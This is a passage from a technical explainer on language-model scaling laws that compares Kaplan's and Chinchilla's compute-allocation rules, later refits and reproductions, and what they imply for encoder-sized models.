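The constants differ slightly from those above because Kaplan and colleagues fitted all four together: Nc is 6.4 × 10^13, Uc is 1.8 × 10^13, and the exponent for data is 0.103. The first term in the brackets measures the shortage of parameters, the second measures the shortage of text, and the outer exponent turns their sum into a loss. If text is unlimited, the second term vanishes and 0.103 cancels, leaving the law for size. If the model is unlimited, the law for data remains. Because the outer exponent is small, halving the sum lowers the loss by only 7%.

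The formula can be applied to decoders the size of BERT-Base and BERT-Large, trained on corpora the size of BERT's and RoBERTa's until they stop improving.

| Parameters, embeddings excluded | 3.9 billion unique tokens | 33 billion unique tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 85 million | 2.85 | 2.80 |
| 302 million | 2.66 | 2.56 |

The larger model on the small corpus is predicted to do much better than the smaller model on the large one, though the larger corpus is slightly beyond the range Kaplan and colleagues tested. Liu and colleagues found the same order in their controlled runs, where RoBERTa-Large trained on 16 gigabytes beat RoBERTa-Base trained on 160. The agreement is only suggestive, because the table gives predicted next-token loss and the RoBERTa runs measured scores after fine-tuning.

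### From the learning curves to the allocation rule

The joint formula has no term for training time, so it cannot show how to divide a compute budget. For that, Kaplan and colleagues fitted a formula to the learning curves of models with ample text:

L(N, S) = (Nc/N)^0.077 + (Sc/S)^0.76.

S is the number of updates, adjusted to what a very large batch would need, and Sc is about 2,100. The first term is the loss the model would reach with unlimited training, and the second is how far the model's current loss is above that. The rule favours larger models because the exponents differ by a factor of ten. Each doubling of the number of updates removes 41% of the second term, so it soon becomes small. After that, only a larger model can reduce the loss much further.

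Training compute is 6 × N × B × S, where B is the batch size in tokens. Kaplan and colleagues set B at the critical batch size, the point beyond which larger batches start to waste compute. It roughly doubles each time the loss falls by 13%. They then replaced S with C/(6NB) and looked for the N that gives the lowest loss. At that point the second term is 0.077/0.76 of the first, or about 10%, whatever the budget. Each quantity then grows as a fixed power of compute:

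N ∝ C^0.73, B ∝ C^0.24, S ∝ C^0.03.

The exponents add up to 1 because compute is the product of the three quantities. The number of processed tokens is B × S, so it grows as C^0.27.

The exponent of 0.73 comes from fitting the best model sizes in the runs, while the derivation gives 0.71. Most runs used a single batch size, which was inefficient for many of them, and Kaplan and colleagues corrected for this. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* that the exponent was 0.88 without the correction. Even 0.73 is probably too high, partly because of the long warmup and the way Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters.

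If the compute budget grows a hundredfold, the rule multiplies the parameters by 100^0.73, or about 29, and the processed tokens by 100^0.27, or about 3.5. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) converts the rule to absolute numbers as N = 3.6 × 10^-6 × C^0.73, with C in operations. The first row below uses the budget from the earlier example of a 125-million-parameter encoder, and the token counts come from C = 6ND.

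| Training compute | Parameters | Processed tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 10^19 | 1.3 billion | 11 billion | 8 |
| 9 × 10^21 | 38 billion | 39 billion | 1 |

At the smaller budget, Kaplan's rule gives a model size not far from Chinchilla's, which is about 870 million parameters. Most encoders have budgets closer to the first row than the second, so the dispute over the exponent matters much more for the largest decoders.

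### Why stop before the model has finished learning

Kaplan and colleagues describe larger models as more sample-efficient, meaning that they reach a given loss after processing fewer tokens. The smallest model that can reach a particular loss can need almost 100 times as many tokens as a very large one.

A small model reaches a given loss when it is already close to the lowest loss it can reach, and by then each further update reduces the loss only slightly. A larger model can reach a lower loss, so it passes the same point while it is still improving quickly. Each of its updates takes more compute, but it needs so many fewer updates that the total compute is lower.

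Kaplan and colleagues quantify this by comparing two ways to reach the same loss. One developer trains until the loss is 2% above the lowest its model could reach, which they take to be typical practice. Another follows the rule and stops at 10% above its own model's minimum. The second developer needs a model 2.7 times as large but 7.7 times fewer updates, and uses 65% less compute.

The same arithmetic applies to models the size of BERT-Base and BERT-Large. The smaller model has 3.6 times fewer parameters, so its loss floor is about 10% above the larger model's, at the loss where the larger model should stop training. By Kaplan and colleagues' fit, a decoder of BERT-Base's size would need practically unlimited training to match a BERT-Large-sized decoder that stopped at the efficient point. This result depends heavily on the formula having the right shape near the floor, where a small error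 in either exponent greatly changes the estimated compute.

Moderate departures from the optimal size matter much less. Kaplan and colleagues calculate that a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times that size needs at most 20% more compute to reach the same loss. They note that the smaller end of this range suits a developer who must also pay to run the trained model.

### How much text a larger model needs

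Kaplan and colleagues also found that a model with 8 times the parameters needs about 5 times the text to avoid overfitting, where a model does worse on unseen text because its training corpus is too small for its size. This follows from their joint formula, in which the corpus has to grow as N^0.74, where N is the number of parameters, to keep the effects of limited text and limited model size in proportion. For 8 times the parameters, 8^0.74 is 4.7.

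This 0.74 is different from the 0.73 in the allocation rule, though the two are easy to confuse. The optimal model size grows as compute to the power 0.73. The number of unique tokens in the corpus must grow as model size to the power 0.74 if the model trains until it stops improving, regardless of the compute budget.

By their formula, a model with N parameters needs roughly 5,000 × N^0.74 unique tokens to keep its loss within about 2% of what unlimited text would give. That is 3.7 billion tokens for a decoder the size of BERT-Base and 9.4 billion for one the size of BERT-Large. BERT's corpus of 3.9 billion tokens would be just enough for the first and less than half enough for the second. The formula therefore implies that BERT-Large would have benefited from more text, but the shortage adds less than 5% to the loss, which is smaller than the gain from the model's extra size.

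The two findings conflict at very large scale. If the best model grows as C^0.73, avoiding overfitting takes a corpus that grows as C^0.54, so 100 times the compute requires 12 times as much text. The allocation rule increases the processed tokens by only 3.5 times. Eventually, training would process too few tokens to avoid overfitting, even if no text were repeated. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the laws would contradict each other at about 10,000 petaflop-days (one petaflop-day is 8.64 × 10^19 operations), to within a factor of ten. They concluded that the laws must fail at or before that point, which they described as many orders of magnitude away.

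### What the experiment leaves open for encoders

Kaplan and colleagues did not train any model by masked prediction. They conjectured that their joint formula might hold for other generative models but did not test this. Masked prediction is a different task, so the formula's constants would almost certainly differ for an encoder, and its exponents might too.

Kaplan et al. also did not fine-tune their models. Loss on books, Wikipedia and other web text improved in step with loss on WebText2, which is good evidence that the gains were not specific to one corpus. But they left open whether a lower loss would bring better results on language tasks. For encoders, RoBERTa's batch-size experiment had already shown that loss and task results do not always improve together.

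Kaplan et al.'s estimate of how much text a model needs may be too high for encoders. They trained every model with the same 10% dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network to limit overfitting, and did not try altering the text between passes. They warned that improvements in either could change the results. Dynamic masking does alter the text between passes, so an encoder may get more out of a small corpus than a decoder does.

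### GPT-3

OpenAI used the scaling laws almost at once. The GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), credits Kaplan and McCandlish in its contributions statement with using scaling laws to guide decisions about model and data size. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and processed 300 billion tokens in training. Brown and colleagues wrote that, based on the Kaplan analysis, they trained "much larger models on many fewer tokens than is typical".

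Their comparison was with models such as RoBERTa. The counts below are theirs and include embeddings.

| Model | Parameters | Processed tokens | Tokens per parameter | Petaflop-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large | 355 million | 2 trillion | 5,600 | 49 |
| GPT-3, 2.7-billion version | 2.65 billion | 300 billion | 113 | 55 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3,640 |

The first two models took about the same compute, and the decoder is more than seven times as large. This shows how far practice had shifted, but not which choice was better, because the models do different jobs and Brown and colleagues did not fine-tune GPT-3.

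*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) describes 1.7 tokens per parameter as close to Kaplan's recommendation, but the formula, taken literally, is more extreme. For GPT-3's compute, it gives 300 to 500 billion parameters, depending on how one treats batch size, and well under one token per parameter. OpenAI therefore followed the advice to build a larger model, but made it much smaller than the formula implies. It was also extrapolating, since GPT-3 has more than a hundred times as many parameters as the largest model used to derive the laws, and its compute was within a factor of three of the point where Kaplan and colleagues expected the laws to break down.

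Brown and colleagues trained eight sizes of GPT-3, from 125 million parameters up, and found that the loss kept falling along the predicted curve with at most a slight departure. This is strong evidence that larger decoders keep improving. The experiment could not show whether training a model with 175 billion parameters was the best use of the available compute, because all eight models processed the same 300 billion tokens and no smaller model was trained on more text.

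Other developers then built larger models without training them on more tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues list AI21's Jurassic, with 178 billion parameters, and DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion, both trained on 300 billion tokens. Microsoft and Nvidia's MT-NLG had 530 billion parameters but was trained on only 270 billion tokens, about half a token per parameter.

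## Chinchilla (2022) and the case for more data

Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind suspected that models such as GPT-3 and Gopher were too large for the 300 billion tokens they were trained on. They trained hundreds of smaller models to measure how best to divide a compute budget between model size and training text. The results suggested that Gopher's budget would be better spent on a model about a quarter of its size, trained on more than four times as much text. They then trained such a model, Chinchilla.

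### The runs and the three estimates

Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 decoders with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, including embeddings. Each run processed 5 to 500 billion tokens from DeepMind's own mixture of web pages, books, news and code, and no run went through the whole corpus more than once. The learning rate fell along a cosine curve that ended when the run did, so even the short runs were complete, whereas Kaplan and colleagues had mostly measured loss partway through long runs. The difference matters because a schedule planned for a run more than 25% longer than the actual one clearly raised the final loss.

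Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the allocation exponent in three ways.

| Method | Exponent for parameters | Exponent for tokens | Best size at Gopher's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train each size for four different lengths, then find the run with the lowest loss at each level of compute | 0.50 | 0.50 | 67 billion |
| Equal-compute sweeps | 0.49 | 0.51 | about 60 billion |
| Fit one formula for loss to all the runs | 0.46 | 0.54 | 40 billion |

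All three exponents are far below Kaplan's 0.73. Sweeps on other text gave similar values, 0.50 for the web corpus C4 and 0.53 for computer code.

### How an equal-compute sweep works

An equal-compute sweep, which researchers often call an isoFLOP sweep, answers the allocation question directly.

1. Fix a compute budget C. Hoffmann and colleagues used nine, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 operations.
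2. Pick a range of model sizes and give each one the tokens that the budget allows, D = C/(6N).
3. Train every model to the end and record its final loss.
4. Plot the loss against the logarithm of N. The points form a valley, because the smallest models lack capacity and the largest have processed too little text. Fit a parabola to the points and read off its lowest point, which is the best size for that budget.
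5. Repeat for the other budgets, then plot the best sizes against compute on logarithmic axes. The slope of the line through them is the allocation exponent.

The table below uses a single compute budget, the 9 × 10^19 operations from the earlier 125-million-parameter example. The losses are predictions from Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, explained in the next part, not measurements.

| Parameters | Processed tokens | Tokens per parameter | Predicted loss |
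|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 120 billion | 960 | 2.709 |
| 250 million | 60 billion | 240 | 2.618 |
| 500 million | 30 billion | 60 | 2.574 |
| 1 billion | 15 billion | 15 | 2.571 |
| 2 billion | 7.5 billion | 3.8 | 2.609 |
| 4 billion | 3.75 billion | 0.9 | 2.687 |

A parabola through the losses at 500 million, 1 billion and 2 billion parameters has its lowest point at about 740 million. The curve is very flat there, and doubling the model from 500 million to 1 billion parameters changes the loss by only 0.003, so a sweep needs precise loss measurements to locate the minimum.

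The valley is also not exactly a parabola. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) showed that one side is steeper than the other whenever size and data have different exponents, which shifts the fitted parabola's lowest point away from the true one. With Chinchilla's exponents, the error is only 0.3% if the sizes range from half to twice the optimum, and about 4% if they range from a sixteenth to sixteen times the optimum.

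Sweeps centred on the wrong sizes cause larger errors. Using the sweeps that Meta published for its Llama 3 models, Czech and colleagues found that the parabola method gave a best token count about 60% higher than a direct fit of the loss formula did. That error would waste 6.5% of the compute for the largest Llama 3 model. On Chinchilla's own data, projected to the compute of the 70-billion-parameter model, they estimated the waste at 38%, or 12.5% after filtering out badly placed points. The parabola method is popular because it is simple, but Czech and colleagues argue that the direct fit is nearly as easy and more accurate.

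### The loss formula and its minimum

Hoffmann and colleagues' formula for the loss has three terms:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

with E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text, because nobody can predict the next word perfectly. The second term is the penalty for a finite model, and the third is the penalty for finite training. N includes the embedding table.

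With a fixed budget, D = C/(6N), so a larger model shrinks the second term and enlarges the third. Replacing D in the formula gives

L(N) = E + A/N^α + B × (6N/C)^β.

The minimum is where the derivative with respect to N is zero. Multiplying that derivative by N gives −αA/N^α + βB/D^β, so at the best split

αA/N^α = βB/D^β.

Each side is the drop in loss from a small percentage increase in one input, the same balance that explained how BERT-Large could be undertrained. Solving for N gives

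N = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)) × (C/6)^(β/(α+β)).

The allocation exponent is therefore β/(α+β). The printed constants give 0.28/0.62 = 0.45. With more decimal places, α = 0.3392 and β = 0.2849, the exponent is 0.46, as in the paper. The sweeps gave 0.49 and the four-length runs 0.50. With an exponent of 0.50, the best number of tokens per parameter is constant, but with 0.46 it rises by about 22% for every tenfold increase in compute.

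For the budget of 9 × 10^19 operations, the more precise constants give a best model of 740 million parameters and 20 billion tokens, or 28 tokens per parameter. The two sides of the condition are then equal:

- 0.3392 × 406.4/N^0.3392 = 0.135
- 0.2849 × 410.7/D^0.2849 = 0.135

At Gopher's budget of 5.76 × 10^23 operations, the same calculation gives 40 billion parameters and 2.4 trillion tokens, which is 59 tokens per parameter.

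### Where the ratio of 20 comes from

The well-known figure of 20 tokens per parameter comes from the other two methods. Dividing Hoffmann and colleagues' token counts by the model sizes gives these ratios.

| Parameters | Four-length runs | Equal-compute sweeps | Loss formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 20 | 19 | 23 |
| 1 billion | 20 | 20 | 27 |
| 10 billion | 21 | 22 | 41 |
| 67 billion | 22 | 25 | 61 |
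| 1 trillion | 21 | 27 | 94 |

At 400 million parameters, roughly the size of a large encoder, the three methods give nearly the same ratio of training tokens to parameters. At 10 billion parameters, still within the range of the experiment, the loss formula's ratio is about twice the other two, and the gap widens at larger sizes. DeepMind used the ratio near 20 for its one large-scale test.

### Chinchilla against Gopher

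Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and processed 1.4 trillion tokens in training, while Gopher has 280 billion parameters and processed 300 billion. Hoffmann and colleagues describe the two models' training compute as the same, but by the 6ND estimate Chinchilla used about 17% more, with 5.9 × 10^23 operations against 5.0 × 10^23 for Gopher.

| Test | Chinchilla (70 billion) | Gopher (280 billion) |
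|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103, perplexity (lower is better) | 7.16 | 7.75 |
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 67.6% | 60.0% |
| BIG-bench, average of 62 varied tasks | 65.1% | 54.4% |
| RACE-h, school reading comprehension | 82.3% | 71.6% |
| LAMBADA, predicting a passage's last word | 77.4% | 74.5% |
| Natural Questions, answered from memory with 64 examples | 35.5% | 28.2% |
| HellaSwag, choosing a sensible continuation | 80.8% | 79.2% |
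| PIQA, everyday physical reasoning | 81.8% | 81.8% |

Chinchilla did better than Gopher on 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and worse on four. It also beat MT-NLG, which is more than seven times its size, on LAMBADA and on all but one of the common-sense tests they shared. Because Chinchilla has a quarter of Gopher's parameters, it needs about a quarter of the compute to run.

Besides changing the model size and token count, Hoffmann and colleagues changed the optimiser, stored a more precise copy of the weights during training, altered the tokenizer slightly and adjusted the mix of text. In a separate test at 680 million parameters, the new optimiser and more precise weights together clearly beat Gopher's setup, so some of Chinchilla's lead comes from the recipe. Hoffmann and colleagues did not train a Gopher-sized model with the new recipe. They also warned that Chinchilla's training text, over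 four times as large as Gopher's, was more likely to include some of the language-modelling test passages, so they put more weight on tests such as MMLU.

The loss formula gives 1.97 for Gopher and 1.92 for Chinchilla, which suggests that the split between parameters and data alone would give Chinchilla a lead of 0.05. The two WikiText perplexities correspond to a loss gap of 0.08. The formula was not fitted to WikiText, so the two gaps need not match, but the larger measured gap means that the training recipe and overlap with the test text may also have contributed to the lead.

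A smaller test better isolates the effect of how compute is split between parameters and data. For a budget of 10^21 operations, Kaplan's rule gives an optimal size of about 4.7 billion parameters, and Hoffmann's gives about 2.9 billion. Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model close to each size with the same batch size, learning rate and proportions, and the smaller one had the lower final loss.

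### What the advice amounts to

Hoffmann and colleagues recommended training smaller models on more text than was usual in 2022. They estimated that a model of GPT-3's size should be trained on 3.7 trillion tokens, twelve times what GPT-3 got. But they did not conclude that data matters more than size in general. If the compute budget grows tenfold, their result multiplies both parameters and tokens by about 3.2, while Kaplan's rule multiplies parameters by 5.5 and tokens by 1.8.

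Whether a model benefits more from extra data or extra parameters depends on how much of each it already has. The two sides of the optimality condition measure these benefits, and their values differ greatly between Gopher and the 125-million-parameter model in the sweep table.

| Model | Fall in loss from 1% more parameters | Fall in loss from 1% more tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Gopher (280 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens) | 0.0002 | 0.0006 |
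| 125 million parameters, 120 billion tokens | 0.0025 | 0.0008 |

By the formula, more tokens would have helped Gopher about three times as much as more parameters. For the small model, which has as many parameters as RoBERTa-Base, more parameters would help more than more tokens.

The runs repeated hardly any text, so the experiment also cannot separate the effect of longer training from that of a larger corpus. Chinchilla went through the Wikipedia portion 3.4 times and the main web portion 1.24 times. Hoffmann and colleagues left training on repeated text to future work. They expected a similar trade-off between model size and data in other kinds of model but trained only decoders.

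*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* assumes Chinchilla's law is correct and estimates that, at 2023 compute budgets, developers who switched to it from Kaplan's could reach the same loss with 3.7 times less compute. The reduction is much smaller at the scale of Kaplan and colleagues' experiments.

### Epoch AI's refit

The fitted formula gave a different result from the other two methods, and a later reanalysis explained why. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) refitted the formula for the research group Epoch AI. They recovered 245 runs from a figure in Hoffmann and colleagues' paper that plots each run as a coloured dot. The dot's position gave the model size and compute, and its colour gave the loss to within about 0.01. They left out five runs with very high losses, all large models trained on very few tokens, and fitted the same formula to the other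 240.

| | Original fit | Epoch AI's refit |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085 |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 |
| Allocation exponent | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Best size at Gopher's compute | 40 billion | 72 billion |
| Best token count at Gopher's compute | 2.4 trillion | 1.3 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | 59 | 18 |

The last three rows come from substituting each set of constants into the solution for N. The refit gives values very close to the 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens that DeepMind chose.

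Besiroglu and colleagues found two errors in the original, one of which was rounding. Hoffmann and colleagues printed the data exponent as 0.28 when their fit had given 0.2849. The formula raises the token count to that power, so the rounding inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. For Gopher's compute budget, the printed constants give a best model size of 32 billion parameters, while the unrounded ones give 40 billion.

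The more serious mistake was in the fitting, where Hoffmann and colleagues' program averaged the errors over all the runs instead of summing them. This made each remaining improvement numerically so small that the optimiser stopped before reaching the best fit. Sebastian Borgeaud, one of the lead authors, confirmed the problem. It also explains why the paper's confidence interval for the exponent is strangely narrow, running only from 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would require about 600,000 training runs. Their own 80% interval is about 50 times wider.

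### Whether the ratio survived

Besiroglu and colleagues found that the Chinchilla paper's original formula implied a ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, while their corrected formula gives about 20, in line with the paper's other two methods. The refit therefore removed the main evidence within the paper against a ratio of 20. The corrected exponent of 0.51 also agrees with the other two methods, and *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) gets the same exponent from the recovered data.

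The ratio also holds up under some changes to the parameter counts. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that the model sizes printed in the Chinchilla paper differ by up to 15% from the sizes they calculated from the listed layers and widths. They refitted the formula with three versions of the counts, and the best ratio stayed near 20 each time. But when they added or subtracted a fixed number of parameters for every model, which is roughly what happens when one study counts embeddings and another does not, the best ratio rose or fell with the compute budget.

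Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is less certain than its finding that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) fits a different formula to Chinchilla's runs and again finds exponents close to a half, but a best ratio of about 36. The ratio also depends on the training recipe and the text. Besiroglu and colleagues cite work by DeepSeek in which better text lowered the best ratio. Wang (2026), in a blog post, reports about 10.5 for nanochat, a small open-source training program by Andrej Karpathy. More than half of nanochat's parameters are in lookup tables that need no arithmetic, so its ratio depends heavily on whether one counts them.

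Extrapolating to larger runs adds further uncertainty. For runs of 10^26 operations or more, Besiroglu and colleagues' interval for the best ratio is 4 to 40. Very different constants can fit the same runs almost equally well. At 100 billion tokens, for example, E plus the data term is 2.00 in the original fit and 2.01 in the refit, although B differs fivefold. Mlodozeniec and Frei (*Ambiguous Fits*, 2026) searched for alternatives to the standard fit on four published sets of runs, including Chinchilla's. For each set, they found formulas that matched the data at least as well but gave estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss far beyond the data that differed by a factor of 14 to 146.

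Encoder training budgets fall within the range that Hoffmann and colleagues tested, where the exact ratio of tokens to parameters hardly matters near the optimum. With Epoch AI's constants and 9 × 10^19 operations, the predicted loss is 2.576 at 10 tokens per parameter, 2.567 at the optimum of 23 and 2.571 at 40. It rises to 2.738 at 960 tokens per parameter, the ratio for the 125-million-parameter model.

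## Why Kaplan and Chinchilla disagreed, and how well either formula fits

Kaplan's exponent of 0.73 puts most extra compute into a larger model, and Chinchilla's 0.50 splits it evenly between model and data. The two differ even though both teams trained ordinary decoders, largely on web text. Hoffmann and colleagues suspected the cause was that Kaplan's team had not matched the learning rate schedule to the length of each run. Two independent groups found in 2024 that the schedule had little to do with it. The largest cause was the way Kaplan's team counted parameters, which distorts the results most for small models.

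### Repeating Kaplan's experiment

Porian and colleagues trained decoders in 16 sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters, in more than 900 runs. They used OpenWebText2, which has about 30 billion tokens and resembles Kaplan's Reddit-linked pages, and RefinedWeb, which has about 600 billion tokens and resembles the web pages in DeepMind's mixture. They estimated the exponent by comparing models of different sizes trained with equal compute. The 12 compute budgets doubled from 1.25 × 10^16 to 2.6 × 10^19 operations. The largest is close to what BERT-Base took to train, about 2.2 × 10^19 operations if Google used short sequences for most of the run.

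They began by copying Kaplan's settings: a batch of about 524,000 tokens for every model, a warmup of 3,000 updates, a learning rate that then fell slowly until 131 billion tokens, and a parameter count without the output layer. They then corrected one setting at a time. Each row below keeps the corrections from the rows above it, except that the last row goes back to a constant learning rate.

| Setting | Exponent, OpenWebText2 | Exponent, RefinedWeb | Best tokens per parameter, RefinedWeb |
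|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's settings | 0.86 | 0.84 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Count the output layer | 0.70 | 0.71 | 9 to 232 |
| Shorten the warmup | 0.60 | 0.60 | 7 to 50 |
| Match learning-rate decay to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 | 10 to 39 |
| Tune the optimiser, without decay | 0.52 | 0.50 | 14 to 16 |

The largest drop came from the output layer, which turns a decoder's final vector into a score for every entry in the vocabulary. It has as many weights as the embedding table, and a decoder multiplies by all of them at every token. Kaplan and colleagues left it out of their compute, perhaps because their models used the same weights for the embedding table and the output layer. In Porian and colleagues' models, the output layer holds 94% of the weights at 5 million parameters, 30% at 108 million and 8% at 901 million, so leaving it out makes small models look far smaller and seem to need far less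 compute. The largest of the 16 models is 174 times the size of the smallest, but about 2,500 times on Kaplan's count, so model size appears to grow much faster than it does.

Kaplan's warmup, the period when the learning rate rises to its full value, was too long for small models. It lasted 3,000 updates, or 1.57 billion tokens. At the smallest compute budget, 20 tokens per parameter would mean training a 10-million-parameter model on about 200 million tokens, so the run would end an eighth of the way through the warmup. Small models therefore did best when trained on many more tokens than they otherwise needed, because this got them past the warmup. After that point, the best token count rose only slowly, and nearly all the extra compute went into model size.

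Porian and colleagues instead gave each model a warmup of one token per parameter. The exact length mattered little. For a 108-million-parameter model, varying the warmup from a quarter of that length to eight times that length changed the loss by less than 0.02.

The last correction was to the optimiser settings. With Kaplan's fixed batch, the 200-million-token run would make fewer than 400 updates, which is probably too few. Porian and colleagues ran 642 trials on models of up to 221 million parameters to find good batch sizes and learning rates, then extrapolated to the larger models. The earlier runs had used a batch of 256 sequences for every model, but the best batch ranged from 20 for the smallest model to 640 for the largest. With small batches, Adam also needed to average squared gradients over more steps.

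With everything tuned, the exponent on RefinedWeb was 0.50. Extrapolating the fit to Chinchilla's compute gave a model size within 15% of Chinchilla's, even though the experiment stopped at less than a ten-thousandth of that compute.

Porian and colleagues tuned each model at 20 tokens per parameter, which could have biased their result towards that ratio. They estimated that ideal tuning at every ratio would change the exponent by less than 0.032 and move it further from Kaplan's.

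### Learning-rate decay

Kaplan's runs had almost no learning-rate decay at the budgets that determined the exponent. In Porian and colleagues' reproduction, the best runs used at most 10 billion tokens, by which point a schedule that ends at 131 billion has lowered the rate by less than 1.5%. Hoffmann and colleagues were therefore right that the two schedules differed. But giving each run its own full decay lowered the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57, and the final setup reached 0.50 with no decay.

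Decay still lowers the loss, and by more at larger budgets, so it is worth using. But it barely changes which model size is best.

### Why Kaplan's paper has both 0.73 and 0.88

Kaplan and colleagues plotted the rule without correcting for batch size, so the line in their figure has an exponent of 0.88. Their text gives the corrected exponent, 0.73.

Porian and colleagues checked this by putting back the other two mistakes, the missing output layer and the long warmup, while keeping their tuned batch sizes. With only one of the three problems fixed, they got an exponent of 0.72, close to Kaplan's 0.73.

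The correction changes little for an encoder-sized budget. At one petaflop-day, the best model has 1.6 billion parameters under the plotted rule and 1.3 billion under the corrected one.

### Getting Kaplan's answer out of Chinchilla's formula

Pearce and Song reached a similar conclusion mostly with algebra. They assumed Chinchilla's formula was true and worked out what Kaplan's team would have found using its own way of counting parameters.

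1. Relate the total parameter count to the count without embeddings. If depth grows in step with width, the layers have a number of weights proportional to width cubed, while the embedding table is proportional to width. The embeddings therefore grow as the cube root of the rest. For Chinchilla's models the fit is N_total = N + 47,491 × N^(1/3), where N leaves out the embeddings.
2. Put this expression into Chinchilla's loss formula, and count compute as 6 × N × D, without embeddings, as Kaplan did.
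3. Use the formula to generate learning curves for 20 imaginary models, from 790 parameters to 1.58 billion, which is the range Kaplan's team trained.
4. Find the best size at each level of compute and fit a power law through the results.

The exponent was 0.78 with Epoch AI's constants and 0.74 with the original ones. Counting all parameters lowers these values to 0.51 and 0.46, respectively.

The reason is easiest to see at the small end, where almost all the weights are embeddings. There the total grows only as the cube root of N, so the term A/N_total^α falls as N^(−α/3). Replacing α with α/3 in the allocation exponent β/(α+β) gives

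β/(α/3 + β) = 0.366/(0.116 + 0.366) = 0.76.

Nothing about the models has changed, only the unit of size.

Pearce and Song also trained five very small decoders, with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters, on books. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out embeddings. Their runs also agree with Porian and colleagues about the learning rate. The exponent was 0.58 with one rate for every size and 0.49 with the best rate for each size. It was also 0.49 with separate decay schedules for six training lengths.

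The simulation assumes that Chinchilla's formula holds for models of a thousand parameters, but the smallest model Hoffmann and colleagues trained had tens of millions. It also leaves out the warmup, which accounts for a large part of the gap in Porian and colleagues' runs. The training experiments are therefore stronger evidence of how much each cause contributed, though the algebra is still useful for showing how the bias changes with model size.

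### What the count means for encoders

Pearce and Song's derivation gives a local exponent at any model size, which is the slope you would measure around that size with embeddings left out. The values below use Epoch AI's constants.

| Parameters without embeddings | Comparable model | Local exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | Very small encoder, half its weights in embeddings | 0.85 |
| 85 million | BERT-Base | 0.62 |
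| 302 million | BERT-Large | 0.56 |
| 1 billion | | 0.54 |
| Very large | Chinchilla and above | 0.51 |

The bias is largest for tiny encoders, still considerable at BERT-Base's size and nearly gone at a billion parameters. It therefore affects scaling studies of encoder-sized models more than studies of models the size of modern chatbots.

Embeddings make up about 39 million of RoBERTa-Base's 125 million weights, or 31%. This counts the position vectors and a vocabulary of about 50,000 at a width of 768. In BERT-Large the share is about 9%, because the vocabulary is smaller and the rest of the model is larger.

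However, an encoder's compute count need not include the whole output table, because an encoder uses its output layer only at the masked positions. With 15% masking, RoBERTa-Base's 39 million output weights add about as much compute per token as 6 million ordinary weights. Kaplan's way of counting compute is therefore nearly right for an encoder, though it is badly wrong for a small decoder.

Embeddings also store information, so Pearce and Song recommend counting them in a model's size. If they are right, an encoder gets much of its capacity for very little compute. Some of the higher exponent at small sizes would then be a real feature of encoders rather than a counting mistake, and it would make sense to put a little more than half of any extra compute into the layers. This is a guess from formulas fitted to decoders, as neither group trained an encoder.

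The convention for counting parameters also changes what "20 tokens per parameter" means. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues, 2026) sets the number of training tokens at 20 times the total parameter count. One of its models has 186 million parameters, but only 96 million are outside the embedding and output tables. That model is therefore trained on 39 tokens for each parameter in its layers, compared with 22 for the paper's 2.6-billion-parameter model. Applying the rule to the smaller count would give the first model about half as many training tokens.

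### Whether size and data act independently

Porian and colleagues and Pearce and Song both confirmed Chinchilla's exponent, but the formula behind it could still be wrong. Chinchilla's formula adds a penalty for limited model size to a penalty for limited training data, and neither penalty depends on the other, so the mixed derivative ∂²L/∂N∂D is zero. The formula therefore predicts that doubling a given amount of text would lower the loss by the same amount for a model of 100 million parameters as for one of 10 billion.

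Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, tested this with about 1,000 decoders, which took roughly 3 million hours of processor time. They found that the gain from more data depends on model size. Their law, Farseer, keeps the general shape of Chinchilla's formula but turns its constants into functions of N:

L(N, D) = U(N) + B(N)/D^(A(N)).

U(N) is the loss the model would reach with unlimited text, and A(N) sets how quickly the loss approaches that value as text is added. Each function is an exponential of a power of N, so the law has nine fitted constants, compared with five in Chinchilla's. When Li and colleagues predicted six runs outside the grid they had fitted, including one of 25 billion parameters, the average error was 0.50%, compared with 2.68% for Chinchilla's formula.

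Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues at Meta (2026) looked for a simpler fix in *Skaling*. They first estimated the mixed derivative directly by fitting small polynomials to neighbouring runs. It was nonzero everywhere on the grid and mostly negative, which means that size and data reinforce each other. The effect is modest, and size and data look almost independent in the first derivatives.

Their formula adds a single exponent, k, to Chinchilla's:

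L(N, D) = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E.

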